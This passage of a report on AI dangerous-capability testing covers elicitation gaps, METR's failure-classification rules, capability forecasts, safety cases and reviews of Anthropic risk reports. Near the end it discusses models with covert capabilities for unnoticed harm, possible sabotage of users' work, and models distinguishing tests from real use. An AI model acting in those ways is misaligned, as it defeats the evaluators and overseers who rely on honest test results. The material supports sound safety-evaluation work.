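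Testing one system with every addition may not solve the counting problem, because agents can do worse when they have more tools. In *EvoHarnessBench*, agents failed some tasks they had previously solved once they had more tools and skills to choose from. In Spera's mathematics, a larger set of capabilities can always reach at least as much as a smaller one, but a model may not do everything that is possible when it is tested. If an agent succeeded 40% of the time with two suitable tools and 15% with all ten, the test with all ten would understate the risk, because an attacker could remove the other eight.

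Some additions also exclude each other. An agent can't run in two competing scaffolds at once, and two versions of a model fine-tuned on different data are separate models, so there may be no single system that includes every addition.

The full system is still worth testing, and removing one addition at a time takes only ten more runs. If the score rises when an addition is removed, that addition was interfering. Switching everything on is the right way to check permissions, because a reviewer reads them from a list and the result doesn't depend on which tools the model chooses.

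### METR's rules for interpreting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation mainly address the first premise. Testers train the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and they give it the best scaffold available. They improve this agent on practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks and read every failure. What they do next depends on the cause:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or an agent that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
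- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to correct such problems on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the test count as failures.
- In a trade-off, a fix for one task would cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, for example. Testers can treat this as spurious, or work on it during practice and then let the remaining failures count.

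At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the score and that their safety margin is wide enough. They don't have to prove that no such improvement exists, since someone who tried a hundred strategies might find one that works. METR suggests checking the declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected capability with what the model later achieves.

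These rules are a good defence against careless testing, but they don't settle much of the second premise. METR counts a failure as real when the agent lacks specialist knowledge or facts that matter only for a particular task. Retrieval and skill files supply both. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 40 tasks, and 8 of its failures are spurious. The corrected score is 28 of 40, or 70%. If 5 of the remaining failures came from missing specialist facts, a customer with the right database could reach 33 of 40, or 82.5%, even though the testers followed the guidelines.

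A developer that wants a low score can also label too many failures as real. To guard against this, METR says an outsider should read the records. When METR published its categories, it described them as reasoned guesses and had not yet tried the whole method on a model.

### Forecasting with weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict how far elicitation and new models would raise scores. Their method has two steps. A straight line predicts the best models' Elo rating, which comes from people's preferences between chatbot answers, from the release date. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

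rating = a × date + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d))).

The low-elicitation forecast fits the curve to results from 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards. The gap between the two forecasts is an estimate of how much a developer's own simple test might miss.

| Forecast from February 2025 | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
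|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

For cybersecurity, Pimpale and colleagues predicted slower progress than occurred. Their 95% interval for a high-elicitation score of 90% on Cybench ran from April 2026 to April 2029, but Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93%, came out in early 2026, before the interval began. The comparison is inexact because testers don't always use the same Cybench challenges, but a safety margin based on this forecast would have been too narrow.

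The forecast put weak and strong elicitation 33 points apart on SWE-bench in January 2026. Later that year, Liu and Han compared scaffolds and found a gap of only 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5, so a margin measured on one generation of models can be far too wide for the next.

Pimpale and colleagues expected problems of this kind. They had few frontier models to learn from, and they warned that models trained to reason at length could progress faster than predicted. When they tested the method on older data, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, but some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead. The method also needs years of public scores from many scaffolds, which are available for coding, but most tests of dangerous biology have no public leaderboard.

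### Testing the whole task

A more direct remedy is to build the strongest system available and test it on the complete task. This covers the interactions between steps, including errors that carry over from one step to the next and retries that recover from a failure. OpenAI's browser test of Astra took this approach.

Such tests are slow, so testers can run only a few. In September, METR (2026) summarized its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had access for ten business days and tested capabilities on five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not intend it to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

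A small number of tasks can reveal an ability but can hardly rule one out. If a system fails all n tasks in a fair sample, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent fails all five tasks in an evaluation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 45%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 tasks with no successes, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Nobody is likely to run 299 tasks that each occupy an agent for days.

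In biology, testers can't carry out the dangerous task, so they have to choose a harmless one that resembles it. The result of a whole-task test also applies only to the system as it was on the test date. It supports the third premise only for the tools the testers had, and if the system fails, they may not know which part caused the failure.

### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A safety case combines this evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers keep a case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as the developer's claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

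Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists ways the system could cause unacceptable harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical person without security training who uses the system to find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security worker could.
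2. For each of these, it chooses test tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them.
3. It decides how to run the tests, for example with the agent working alone or with a person helping it.
4. It presents the results and shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability.

Each step depends on a side-claim, for example that the tasks resemble real attacks. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that interaction effects may make the combined scores a poor measure of real capability. This is the third premise in another form, and the template does not resolve it. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the chosen tasks and thresholds. For a complete safety case, they also presume that individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable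 total, and they expect developers to support this with outside assessments.

They handle the second premise with strict thresholds and monitoring. The developer watches public leaderboards for better scaffolds, revises the safety case when circumstances change, and has a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. They concede that some people will keep their improvements secret, that a government may have private training data, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

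The template keeps its list of scenarios manageable by concentrating on the easiest ones, because a system that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a difficult one. This reasoning is reasonable for a model alone, but a specialised tool can make a hard step easy without helping with simpler steps. The list therefore needs at least one scenario for each powerful tool that people are likely to connect to the model.

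Developers also cannot rely on inability arguments indefinitely. OpenAI could no longer make one for Astra in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The safety case for such models has to rest on safeguards.

### Stating the assumptions and retesting when one breaks

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and that outside experts review the justifications. They name three assumptions for an existing model: that testers considered every important route to harm, that the test tasks are a valid stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate.

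Failing a test rules out a dangerous task only if the task requires the tested skill, and a later tool can remove that requirement. A model that can't convert a chemical name into a structure will still fail a test of that skill, but ChemCrow gives it a tool that does the conversion. The assumption that the skill is necessary should therefore apply to the systems people can build, and a developer could write it as "no available tool performs this step".

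Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind predictions about future models, and several also apply to an existing model with new additions. One is that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability, with enough extra training compute in between for testers to notice them. Adding a tool requires no extra training, so a system can become dangerous without first showing those signs. Another is that testers track everything that increases capability. A developer knows its own training methods but can't see additions such as a customer's private database.

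Their proposal would stop development, and certain deployments, when the justifications are inadequate. This gives it force, but it is also the main difficulty, because they think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt most frontier development, while one who applied it loosely would collect standard paragraphs that nobody could test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute.

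*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes relying on a test only as far as its assumptions justify. The provider supplies evidence about the system's capabilities and known limits, and whoever deploys the system has to justify applying that evidence to their own setting. For example, a hospital that connects a model to its records would have to explain why the developer's results still apply.

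A list of assumptions is most useful if each one comes with an event that would break it and a test to repeat.

| Assumption | Event that breaks it | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No available tool does the step the model failed | Someone releases one | That step, with the tool |
| The product keeps nothing between sessions | The developer switches memory on | Long tasks, with notes from earlier attempts |
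| Customers can't change the parameters | The developer allows fine-tuning | Dangerous tasks, after worst-case fine-tuning |
| No willing model can do its share of the harmful task | A better open-weight model appears | The whole task, divided between the two models |

This is more precise than a fixed timetable, and it fits the legal duties to reassess a model when the reasons for accepting its risk no longer hold. But somebody has to notice the event, and nobody outside the company would see a private tool. Even when a developer learns of a public one, it may need weeks to repeat the test while people are already using the tool. A regular review catches some changes that no one thought to list, so it makes sense to have both regular and event-triggered reviews.

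### A low-risk judgement that depends on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of reasoning in its part on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own. The first claim there is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that these abilities are stronger than it believes, and that they might change suddenly as models grow.

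In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk.

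The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The conclusion is still informative. If the models are harmless mainly because they aren't capable enough, a better scaffold, longer memory or wider permissions could make them harmful even if their aims stay the same. Anthropic is well placed to watch for this inside the company, where it chooses what its models can use, but it knows much less about the systems its customers build.

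Other METR reviews from 2026 suggest that evidence of limited capability is getting weaker. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. Its models had reached the top of most relevant tests, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, but agreed in a review published in May that the risk was low, because later evidence showed that the model could not do such research in important fields. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

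Experience after release has partly filled the gap. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that without evidence from Claude Opus 4.6's public deployment, it would have been less confident that the risk of the model sabotaging its users' work was very low. Such evidence covers many real combinations of tools, but it is available only after people have started using them. For misalignment, METR (2026) now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

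### Why the separate tests are still worth running

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. This gap is broader than the elicitation gap because it also covers scores that are too high, for example when the answers were in the training data or the test was tidier than real work. They add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

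Single-capability tests are still worth running, and they take few enough resources to run on every update. Testers can repeat the same questions many times, which lets them distinguish real changes from chance and compare a model with its predecessor. A high score is also useful evidence by itself. If a model has shown that it can do a dangerous step, uncertainty about capability combinations doesn't make that finding less worrying.

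Testing capabilities separately also helps locate the cause of a failure. If a system fails a whole task, separate scores of 90%, 90% and 2% on three necessary steps show that the third is the problem. The tester can then try ten new tools one at a time on that step, which takes ten short tests, instead of trying every combination of them on the whole task, which takes 1,023 long ones. If none of the tools helps, the whole task remains nearly impossible with any one of them. Some might still work together on the third step, so the tester should also try the few most likely groups.

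A model's weakest skill also shows which later additions to watch for. Because gpt-oss did badly at finding errors in laboratory protocols, these additions would include a program that checks protocols well or a public dataset of corrected protocol errors.

The method works only if the weak step is necessary. Astra, for example, got past one failed attack by using a different flaw. A developer therefore has to list the alternative routes to the same harm and find at least one weak step in each. If it can't do this for every route, the separate tests provide no upper limit, and it has to test the whole task or rely on safeguards.
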